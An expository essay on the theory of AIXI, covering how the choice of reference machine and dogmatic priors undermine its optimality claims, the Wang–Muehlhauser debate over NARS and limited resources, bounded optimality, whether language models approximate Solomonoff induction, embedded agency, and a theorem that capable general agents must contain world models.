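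Hutter proved a general version of this in 2003. In one example, there are two possible environments. In the first, starting with action 1 leads to full reward forever and starting with action 0 leads to no reward forever. In the second, the actions are reversed. No agent can do well in both, because it has to act before it gets any evidence. A related example is a safe with N possible codes, only one of which works. Whatever order an agent tries them in, the right code could be the last one it tries, after N − 1 failures. For a four-digit code, that is 9,999 wrong guesses.

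These are also limit claims, and they hold without the universal prior because the argument doesn't average over environments. They are much weaker than the claim about AIXI's score, but objections to the weights don't affect them.

### What a badly chosen reference machine can do

The weights can be disputed. In the toy case, A had a 1-bit program and B had a 3-bit one, but another reference machine could reverse these lengths. Policy 1 would then score 0.125 and policy 2 would score 0.5, although both would earn the same in A and B as before. The AIXI for the new machine would act like policy 2.

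Leike and Hutter worked out how bad this can get for the full theory. Their main tool is a short lemma showing that a universal prior stays universal if you mix in any one computable environment with any amount of extra weight short of all of it. This holds because universality only requires that every computable environment keep some weight.

Their *indifference prior* makes all actions equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles. The machine that defines the prior uses the first m bits of every program as a key to scramble the agent's actions. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. If the key's bit for a given cycle is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the environment. All keys have the same length and therefore the same weight, so whatever the agent chooses, the environment is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1. The agent's actions therefore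 can't change its expected reward, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying. It can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It includes an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. This environment gets 100 times as much weight as the ordinary mixture, so the agent starts out about 99% sure that departing would end all reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing is worth less than 0.01 on average, so AIXI will keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

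Experience can't correct this mistake. While the agent follows the policy, the added environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight from one to the other. The agent could tell them apart only by departing from the policy, which it calculates it shouldn't do.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can perform worse than chance. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing gets half of them right. It can also keep AIXI playing a poor slot machine forever, provided the machine sometimes pays. There are exceptions, such as an AIXI that maximizes only its next reward, which still succeeds at predicting sequences because threats to later rewards don't affect its choices. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel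 prior", which stops AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on running time and program length, from acting at all.

The intelligence score also depends on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter's corollary "Some AIXIs are Stupid" shows that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another reference machine. AIXI also scores poorly, with no change to its prior, if the measure gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference machine.

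None of this contradicts the limit claim, because the AIXI for each reference machine still has the highest score on that machine. But "AIXI is more intelligent than NARS" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the machine, and a critic can choose one on which a given AIXI scores close to zero.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, a property that doesn't depend on weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including one that always does nothing. If a rival gets more reward than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point take different actions after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives full reward forever if the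 agent takes the given policy's action and no reward if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment.

Legg and Hutter claimed more than the underlying theorem supports when they wrote in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can, including slot-machine problems and prediction. Hutter had been more careful in 2003, noting that the theorem concerns a Bayesian agent built for one particular class of environments, whereas AIXI is one agent for all classes. Leike and Hutter confirmed that the theorem doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments, and that without further assumptions about the reference machine, AIXI isn't guaranteed to succeed at every slot-machine problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal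 prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

Leike and AIXI's inventor, Hutter, concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain", though they thought AIXI might still serve as a gold standard. They attributed this to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it has little but its prior to go on. Tor Lattimore had designed an agent called BayesExp that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever reference machine is used. It does so by taking actions that it calculates will lose it a lot of reward or be very dangerous. It could also meet this standard of optimality by falling into a trap, because anything an agent does in a trap is close to the best it can still do.

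### When does the choice of machine matter?

The standard defence is that the choice of reference machine changes program lengths by at most a constant. Any universal computer can run any other's programs if it first loads an interpreter. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, switching machines adds at most 100 bits to any shortest program, however long, and so lowers an environment's weight by at most a factor of 2^100. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that the field usually treats the choice as largely insignificant and proves only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

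This defence works well for prediction. When Solomonoff's method predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Changing the machine raises this limit by at most a fixed number. A few hundred extra mistakes hardly matter over a million predictions, but they could make all of the first hundred wrong.

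A predictor learns the right answer after every mistake, so evidence eventually overcomes a bad prior. But an agent sees only the consequences of what it does, so an agent with a dogmatic prior never gets the evidence that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI has no theorem like the one that limits the harm a bad prior does to prediction, and their examples show that it can't have one.

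The constant can be small. Leike and Hutter calculated how many extra bits each of their bad machines needs to run an ordinary one. With a threshold of 0.01, the machine for the dogmatic prior needs 7 bits. The number of extra bits an ordinary machine needs to run a dogmatic one depends mainly on the lengths of programs for the ordinary machine and the enforced policy, and a policy such as doing nothing needs only a very short program. A rule that allows only machines with small interpreters would therefore not reliably exclude dogmatic ones.

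Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines are simple, and reported that the order of the basic agents they discussed was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. The 2015 results don't refute this, because Leike and Hutter built their machines to cause problems and called them unnatural themselves. But it is hard to define "natural" without already favouring a particular machine. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the ranking he was looking for does not exist.

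Averaging over universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone would still have to decide how much weight each machine gets. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a mixture over all universal machines gives the same class of priors as single machines do.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, found that the constant can also matter in prediction. They studied predictors whose average loss is at most η bits above that of the ideal predictor. Such a predictor's extra error is only of the order of η when averaged over environments according to the prior. But in a single environment with weight w, the extra error can be of the order of η/w, which grows exponentially with the environment's complexity under the universal prior.

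The proof replaces the predictor's answers with coin tosses for a long stretch after an opening sequence that is very unlikely under the prior. This barely affects average performance, because the opening almost never occurs, but it ruins performance in an environment that always begins that way.

The same paper bounds the loss from moving from one prior to another that gives no environment more than C times its old weight. The bound for the ideal predictor grows with the logarithm of C, while the bound for an approximate one also includes C times η. If the interpreter between two reference machines is 20 bits long, C is about a million. Up to constant factors, the bound is then about 20 for the ideal predictor and about 10,000 for one with an η of 0.01. These are worst-case bounds, so a real predictor may do far better. Still, knowing that a change of reference machine adds only a constant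 loss is much less reassuring for a system that is merely close to ideal.

Some critics reject the weighting whichever machine is used to define it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's effort to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for their formula. Legg and Hutter defended the razor on the grounds that people generally consider it rational to prefer simple hypotheses, and that intelligence tests reward doing so. This is a reason to expect intelligent agents to use the razor in our world, but it less clearly justifies making an agent's score depend mostly on worlds that short programs can describe.

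### A ceiling for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, which Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and has since revised, asks how AI might develop after it reaches human level. Hutter and Legg are among its fourteen authors. The paper sets a high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. Forecasters can approach such a system "from below" by extrapolating current trends, but it may turn out very different from today's systems. The paper therefore also bounds it "from above", with AIXI as the end point of a continuum of intelligence.

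This is sound as a claim about limits, and it is hard to see what other theory could set a limit for systems that nobody can yet describe. If computers can simulate every physical process, as most researchers assume, AIXI's environments include every situation that could physically arise, so the limit applies to a superintelligence of any design. Its ability to learn from data is also limited, because Solomonoff's method has the lowest prediction error on average over computable environments. Both claims carry the same qualification about the prior.

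AIXI's score is the maximum, but nobody can compute it, or the exact score of any other agent. Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007 that it was hard to know how humans would score, and wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might already compare well with them. So the theorem doesn't show how far human intelligence is below the maximum. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, but they rely partly on the practical advantages of software, such as faster processing and perfect copying, which are separate from the theorem. They also say that they don't use the score literally, and that knowing the fundamental limits on ASI doesn't make it easy to predict whether it could, for instance, cure ageing.

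The paper acknowledges a "significant gap" between the theory of AIXI and today's systems. AIXI is uncomputable, it cannot represent itself within the environments it considers, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. The theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and companies may build ASI before anyone closes the gap. The paper still draws a connection, since training a large network to predict varied data could in principle approach Solomonoff's method, but it calls the arguments for this neither complete nor conclusive.

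Genewein and colleagues also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in this one. Restricting the theory to tasks that people care about would invalidate many of its guarantees. Choosing a different reference machine would be less drastic, and they accept that in practice this choice may be more than "a theoretical nuisance". They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then take the place of the prior, and Li and Teng's result suggests that such a predictor could fail on kinds of task that are rare in the data. Li and Teng recommend adding synthetic examples of the rare tasks that matter, which requires someone to decide which tasks matter.

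## Does that theory apply to systems with limited knowledge and computing power?

Well-chosen data might replace AIXI's prior, but its unlimited computing power has no substitute. Wang thought that a system with too little knowledge and time needs a different theory from the start, and he did not regard NARS as a smaller or slower AIXI.

*NARS*, Wang's tutorial on his system, splits the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR) into three conditions. The system has finite processing capacity, works in real time, and is open to unexpected tasks. A chess computer has finite hardware and plays against a clock, but it accepts only chess problems, so it fails the third condition. AIXI fails the first two because it completes an infinite calculation before every move while its environment waits.

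Traditional models of rationality typically assume that the reasoner has enough knowledge, time or memory. Wang argued in *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011) that minor revisions of these models cannot produce one that works under the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources (AIKR). For example, a driver who could compare every route to the airport would take the shortest, but one who is already late uses a different method, following the signs, rather than comparing fewer routes.

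Wang also argued in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* that the idea of computation carries the same assumption. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson explain why. An algorithm treats the same problem the same way every time, using the same resources, whatever the system has been through since. A person who meets an old problem again may solve it differently, or fail. The three researchers want an AGI to vary in this way too, by linking many small steps as it goes. Each step follows an algorithm, but the sequence depends on circumstances that hardly ever recur.

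NARS is still subject to the limit that AIXI sets on every design's score. Wang and colleagues claim only that nobody can *fruitfully* analyse such a system with the traditional theory of computation. Their argument is strongest against claims about what goes on inside a system, where NARS and AIXI differ greatly.

### How NARS works

NARS stores two numbers with each belief. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence so far that supports the belief. *Confidence* is the amount of evidence so far divided by the sum of that amount and a constant, usually 1, that represents future evidence.

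| Ravens seen | Black ravens | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Confidence never reaches 1, because another raven can always turn up. The two numbers alone don't seem to separate NARS from a Bayesian system. A single probability of 0.9 would hide the difference between the last two rows, but a Bayesian system can easily keep a probability distribution over the share of ravens that are black, which holds the same information as the two numbers.

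AIXI and NARS differ in how consistent their beliefs have to be. All of AIXI's predictions come from one set of weights, so they are consistent with one another. A belief in NARS depends only on the evidence used to form it. Suppose NARS believes that robins are birds (frequency 1, confidence 0.9) and that birds fly (frequency 0.9, confidence 0.9). Its deduction rule multiplies the two frequencies to get the new frequency, then multiplies that by both confidences to get the new confidence. It concludes that robins fly, with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.73. Another chain of reasoning may give a different answer about robins, and NARS can hold both answers until it happens to consider them together. It then pools their evidence if they come from separate evidence.

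Whether NARS brings them together depends on what it attends to. It gives every concept, task and belief a priority, and in each short working cycle it picks a few items at random, favoring those with higher priority. It draws whatever conclusion they allow, lowers their priority a little and puts them back. When memory is full, it deletes low-priority items. It can give its best answer so far at any moment, and may give a better one later if it keeps working on the question. AIXI needs none of this because it uses everything it has observed in every decision.

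Goals also compete for attention. A household robot that has to keep the floor clean might believe that the dog brings in mud, and so acquire the goal of keeping the dog outside. The new goal no longer depends on the first, and may persist after the muddy season or conflict with another goal, such as keeping the dog happy. AIXI maximises the same reward throughout, but Wang wrote to Muehlhauser that the goals a system derives under AIKR need not follow logically from its original ones.

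### Does probability theory bind a reasoner with limited time?

Muehlhauser could have replied that NARS is just a poor reasoner, since well-known proofs show that a rational agent's beliefs must obey probability theory. He and Goertzel had already argued about these proofs.

One of them comes from the physicist Richard Cox. He showed that any measure of how plausible statements are must behave like probability if it satisfies a few conditions. One condition is that different routes to the same conclusion must give the same estimate. Goertzel thought that only a mind with arbitrarily large computing power could meet it. An accountant who adds a long column of figures downwards and then upwards sometimes gets two different totals, and a mind with millions of connected beliefs has far more routes to check.

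The other proof uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely and that no rain is also 60% likely. He will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. He spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains. Only someone whose beliefs obey the rules of probability is safe from such bets.

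The proof also requires more than a limited reasoner can do. Someone who has never looked up the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi might reasonably give each of the ten digits a 10% chance. But the digit is a mathematical fact, and standard probability theory requires certainty about those. A bookmaker who has looked it up can win money from this person every time, but an equally ignorant one can't. A limited reasoner's potential losses therefore depend on how much computing its opponents have done.

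Goertzel concluded that the proofs have no bearing on real intelligences, except as inspiration for people "of a certain cast of mind". Muehlhauser answered that finite beings can still approximate the ideal. He thought science had done better than faith or tradition because it came closer to ideal Bayesian reasoning. Goertzel found this account of the history of science naive.

Goertzel's objection is correct, but it only rules out a proof that probability theory is the right standard for limited minds. It doesn't show that anything else works better, and his own design, OpenCog, used probabilistic logic alongside other methods. Muehlhauser's reply depends on the premise that a system closer to the ideal will do better, which he did not argue for.

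Later work partly repaired the betting argument. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Genewein and colleagues list it among the alternatives to AIXI. Logical induction requires only that no *efficient* trader can make unlimited profits by betting at those probabilities while risking a limited sum. The known method for meeting this standard is much slower than the traders it protects against.

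### Two meanings of "approximate"

Muehlhauser said that finite beings can approximate an ideal, and Wang said that NARS does not approximate AIXI, but they may have meant different things by "approximate". One system can approximate another *in score*, by doing nearly as well on some measure, or *in method*, by working in a similar way.

In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, its chess program AlphaZero won 155 games against another program, Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. That gave AlphaZero about 57% of the points, so the two were fairly close in strength, but they chose moves differently. Stockfish examined roughly 60 million positions a second and judged them by rules that people had written and tuned. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 a second and judged them with a neural network that had learned entirely by playing against itself.

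Any limit on how well a program can play chess applies to both Stockfish and AlphaZero. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, for instance, neither program can force a win against a perfect opponent. But their similar scores are no reason to expect them to work the same way internally. Someone who had studied how Stockfish valued a bishop could look for the corresponding number in AlphaZero and not find one.

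The reverse can fail as well. A perfect game player would look ahead to the end of the game, so a program that looks further ahead is closer to it in method. Looking further ahead usually helps in chess, but around 1980 the computer scientist Dana Nau described a family of games in which it makes a program with an imperfect judgement of positions choose worse moves. So the premise Muehlhauser needed is sometimes false, and someone has to check it for each kind of approximation.

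Wang's denial makes the most sense as a claim about method, and it is true of NARS as he designed it. He didn't address the separate question of how close NARS could come to AIXI's score, and nobody has measured this.

### Cut-down versions of AIXI

Some designs approximate AIXI on purpose. Hutter's own version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose an action. Each program must also output an estimate of the reward it will get, and AIXItl uses only programs with a proof that they never overestimate it. In each cycle, it runs all of these programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any agent within the same limits, counting only the reward that each agent can prove it will get.

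The running time for each action is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, about as much as twelve typed characters, and each program is allowed one second, then one action takes about 10^30 seconds, or roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, published a version called MC-AIXI-CTW that ran on an ordinary computer. It considers only rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, rather than all programs. Each rule is a small decision tree, and with a memory of five bits there are 458,330 possible trees. An older technique called context tree weighting averages the predictions of all these trees, with more weight for simpler ones, while updating only six numbers for each new bit. To plan, the agent samples possible futures at random instead of going through all of them.

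Veness and colleagues had the same agent play several small games without telling it the rules. The games included mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit. With enough experience, the agent played these about as well as possible. They also tested it on a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only part of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points.

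This agent approximates AIXI's method by averaging over weighted hypotheses and planning with the result. But AIXI's guarantees came from the breadth of its hypotheses, and this agent considers a much narrower range. For example, if a world gives a reward on every prime-numbered turn, AIXI's hypotheses include a short program for that pattern from the start, while this agent's hypotheses are trees with a short, fixed memory, which can't express it.

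### Why a limited predictor cannot beat all its equals

The guarantee that still holds under such restrictions is easiest to see for prediction. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) extends a standard result to any class of predictors, such as all those that run within a certain time. If a mixture of these predictors gives one of them a weight of *w*, the mixture's total expected loss exceeds that predictor's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. For a weight of one in a thousand, this is less than 10 bits, however long the sequence. A time limit also matches what people can do in practice, since anyone who tries to sample from the universal prior by running random programs will eventually stop waiting, and so samples from a time-limited version.

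The mixture normally takes longer to compute than the predictors in it, and there is a general reason for this. For any computable predictor P, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which P gives the lower probability. P predicts this sequence badly forever, while a second predictor that runs P and then confidently predicts the opposite is always right and takes hardly any longer. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), this means that every computable predictor can fall infinitely far behind another one that needs about the same time.

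So a predictor can keep up with every member of a class only if it has more computing power than they do, or if the class excludes some predictors with as much computing power as it has. Solomonoff's method keeps up with all computable predictors because it is uncomputable. AIXItl keeps up with agents that take time *t* by taking time *t* × 2^*l*, and logical induction also uses more computing time than its traders. This need for extra computing power matters more for Wang's question than AIXI's uncomputability does. A cut-down AIXI running on the same computer as NARS has no general guarantee of doing as well as NARS, although it may do better on most tasks people care about.

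### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian had already proposed a standard that takes limited computers seriously, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program does best on a given machine, instead of which action is best:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l\in L_M} V(l, M, E, U)$$

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs that fit on it, E is the class of environments it will face, and U measures how good each outcome is. V is the expected value, measured by U, of running program *l* on M in E. A program in L_M that maximizes V is *bounded optimal*. One always exists for a finite machine, because only finitely many programs fit on it.

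Russell and Subramanian illustrated the idea with a machine that sorts post. Suppose a letter arrives every two seconds and the machine has to let some through unread if it falls behind. A quick program takes one second per letter and reads 90% correctly. A careful one takes three seconds and reads 99% correctly, but it gets to only two letters in three, so it sorts 66% of the post correctly and the quick program is better. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program takes a second and a half per letter, so it keeps up with the post and is better than the quick one.

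Finding the exact best program is usually too hard, so they also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine *k* times faster, it does at least as well as the best program does on the original machine. The same *k* must work however large the problems get. The program's score therefore only has to approximate the best program's, and the shortfall is measured by how much extra computing speed it needs to catch up.

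It can even deal with unknown deadlines. Suppose a different method is best for each length of time, and nobody knows when the answer will be due. A program can run the one-second method, then the two-second method, then the four-second method and so on, keeping the latest answer. The worst moment to interrupt it is just before the eight-second method finishes, when almost 15 seconds have passed and it has only the four-second answer. A computer four times as fast is enough to make up for this.

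Bounded optimality sets a limit that accounts for finite hardware and real time, so it applies to NARS more closely than AIXI's limit does. For a specified machine, class of environments and measure of success, NARS can't do better than the best program that machine can run. Wang could still object that specifying the environments in advance conflicts with being open to unexpected tasks. The definition also doesn't specify how the best program works, so that program might resemble NARS, AIXI or neither.

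### Is a language model an approximation of Solomonoff's method?

The suggestion that today's language models approach Solomonoff's method concerns *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of data.

Suppose people train a network on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a different coin, with every degree of bias equally common. After three heads in a row, the prediction with the lowest average loss is an 80% chance of heads, the same as a Bayesian calculation over all possible coins would give. A network that minimises its loss must therefore learn to predict 80%, although nobody has programmed it with Bayes' rule or a list of coins. Li and Teng describe this as amortised prediction. The heavy computation needed to compare hypotheses happens during training, and afterwards a single pass through the network gives roughly the same answer.

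If random computer programs replace the coins, the target becomes a limited form of Solomonoff's method. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on length and running time. They then trained several kinds of network to predict the output, including transformers, the kind behind today's language models. They concluded that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. In principle, loosening the limits while enlarging the network and its training data should lead towards Solomonoff's method. Li and Teng add that training must find a good enough predictor.

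Ordinary language models learn from text instead of random programs, but they can also predict other kinds of data. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because it can store likely data in few bits. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a model trained mostly on text, to compress other files. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats designed for images and sound, reached 58.5% and 30.3%. These figures leave out the size of the model, which Solomonoff's method would count against it. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up far more space than the files did.

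*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. It includes a small example in which a predictor can apply Solomonoff's idea directly. The example has 11,250 rules for generating binary sequences, such as repeating patterns. The predictor is given 16 bits, finds every program within its length limit that reproduces them, gives shorter programs more weight and predicts the next 64 bits. Raising the limit from 4 to 26 bits lets it use more programs without any new data.

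Training a language model does not involve listing programs in this way, which is a good reason to deny that it approximates Solomonoff's procedure. But the argument from pretraining only requires the model's score to approximate the score of Solomonoff's method. The argument also depends on what the network learns easily. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and colleagues, 2026) treats an untrained network with random settings as a prior over predictors. If that is right, choosing an architecture is much like choosing a reference machine, and the choice can matter for the same reasons.

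Prediction is also only part of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work showing that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, but AIXI's design still includes explicit planning on top. They leave open how far today's AI agents, which combine a language model with tools and extra computing time, fit that design.

### An agent that is part of its world

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI could not represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI. Each of its hypotheses about the world is a computer program, and no program can compute what AIXI does.

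Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant begin *Embedded Agency* (2019) by comparing AIXI to someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game and affects it only through the controller. A real agent is more like a character inside the game, made of the same material as everything else. A robot can damage its own processor, and a person can copy or alter its program. AIXI can learn that some actions lead to low reward, but none of its hypotheses describes a world that is running AIXI's own computation.

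An embedded agent is also smaller than its world, so it generally can't hold a complete model of that world. Wang arrived at a similar assumption in a different way. On this view, anything that has to understand a world it is part of will normally have insufficient resources.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) changes the theory so that agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, in a class of environments that can contain other agents of the same kind. This changes how they treat one another. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks the other's choice is independent of its own always does better by defecting. An agent that is 90% sure the other will make the same choice expects 0.9 × 3 =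 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting.

Unlike AIXI, the universal agents in the new theory can reason about agents like themselves. But they still start from Solomonoff's prior and are uncomputable, so Wang's objection about resources applies to them as much as to AIXI.

### Translating one design into another

In a working paper, de los Riscos and colleagues propose a method for comparing AGI architectures. They describe each architecture using category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them.

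They describe an architecture in three layers: the permitted workflow, the kinds of knowledge the system can hold and what it can do with them, and the constraints that a working system must satisfy. They compare two doctors who follow the same routine of examining, prescribing and checking the outcome. When a treatment starts to fail, one doctor can decide that what looked like one disease is really two, while the other can only lower their estimate of the treatment's chance of working. This difference would appear in a description of the doctors' knowledge but not of their workflow.

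A translation from architecture A to architecture B matches every component and knowledge operation in A with a counterpart in B. Anyone with a working B system can then treat it as an A system by running the B counterpart of each A step. The resulting A system may break A's constraints, so de los Riscos and colleagues single out the translations whose results always satisfy them. If someone found such a translation between AIXI and NARS, Muehlhauser and Wang would have a specific claim to debate.

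Nobody has such a theory yet. The paper has no case study of NARS. Its case study of AIXI formalizes the history, hypotheses, weights and predictor, but the conditions that set AIXI apart from other Bayesian agents are still in ordinary prose, including the preference for simple programs and the rule of choosing actions by expected reward. The paper marks its section on the properties of architectures as out of date and lists theorems that remain to be proved, including one that AIXI can't be split into modules that work independently.

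The framework also has trouble with neural networks. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation, and every experience changes one entry. A network can estimate the same values, but each experience adjusts weights that many estimates share, so other estimates change too. The network therefore fails the strict condition for matching the table, even if it chooses the same actions. De los Riscos and colleagues suggest a looser condition that would allow for approximation, but they haven't formalised it. They also have no theory of which properties a translation preserves, so even a correct translation between AIXI and NARS wouldn't show which conclusions about AIXI also hold for NARS.

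## Are there properties that every capable system must have?

Researchers can also look for what designs have in common without translating one into another. They start from a level of performance and ask what properties any system that reaches it must have, however it works. An answer would apply to every design that reaches that level, including designs nobody has thought of yet.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth named this programme in *Selection Theorems* (2021). He wanted to know an agent's "type signature", meaning what kind of thing a goal or a world model is and how such parts fit together. A selection theorem describes the type signatures that evolution, training or market competition would favour across a broad class of environments.

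A claim that every capable system must have some property is a requirement claim. The theory of AIXI doesn't supply any requirement claims about an agent's insides, since even a lookup table can score close to the maximum. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must hold an accurate model of its environment.

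### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, assume an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A *world model* is a list of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each one can be.

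A goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences, and the agent may have a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

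The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, a competent agent succeeds at least 54% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't choose at random, but they assume nothing about its architecture, training or the consistency of its preferences.

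Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 30% of the time, and someone who doesn't know this figure wants to infer it from the robot's choices. They give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can flash a green light, then push the door on ten separate occasions and get through at most *k* times. Or it can flash a red light, then push the door on ten separate occasions and get through more than *k* times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chances by picking the likelier option.

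| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Green |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Green |

The best possible robot switches from red to green at *k* = 3, so the questioner estimates that the door opens about three times in ten. The questioner needs to see only the robot's first move, so the robot never has to push the door. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

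A less competent robot gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the robot may pick any option that is at least half as likely as the other. It must still pick red at *k* = 1 and green at *k* = 4, but may pick either at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3. The switch could therefore come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%.

The theorem limits the error for every transition:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

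P is the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and P̂ is the estimate. Each push adds two sub-goals, so fifty pushes need a depth of 101. For the sticky door with a δ of 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of P at that depth and within 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 10,001 must encode the probability to within about 0.02.

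The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident, the permitted error at a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.005. That is five times the probability itself, so an agent could meet the standard while treating the accident as impossible.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount, and had them choose between goals of various depths. With 500 steps and a maximum depth of 10, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171. With 10,000 steps and a maximum depth of 200 or more, it was 0.031. Deeper goals helped the well-trained agents most, presumably because the others had learned the probabilities poorly.

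All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure worked anyway, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for it to work. Because each agent had explicitly learned a model and planned with it, the experiment does not test the more surprising claim that agents trained without an explicit model must contain one too, and support for that claim comes from the proof. The experiment does fairly test whether the procedure can find a model that is there, since the procedure never had access to the agents' models.

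### Which agents escape the theorem?

An agent whose goals are always about the next step doesn't need a world model. If it wants to turn on a light and has two switches that might work, it only has to know which is more reliable. It would make the same choice whether the switches work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can put any useful limit on a transition probability by studying such an agent, even an optimal one. In their proof, every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and nothing about those effects can be inferred from the agent's choices.

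Specialised systems can also be exceptions. A chess program may be excellent at winning but unable to aim for anything else, such as losing in exactly forty moves. It then doesn't make the series of either-or choices from which we could infer the probabilities.

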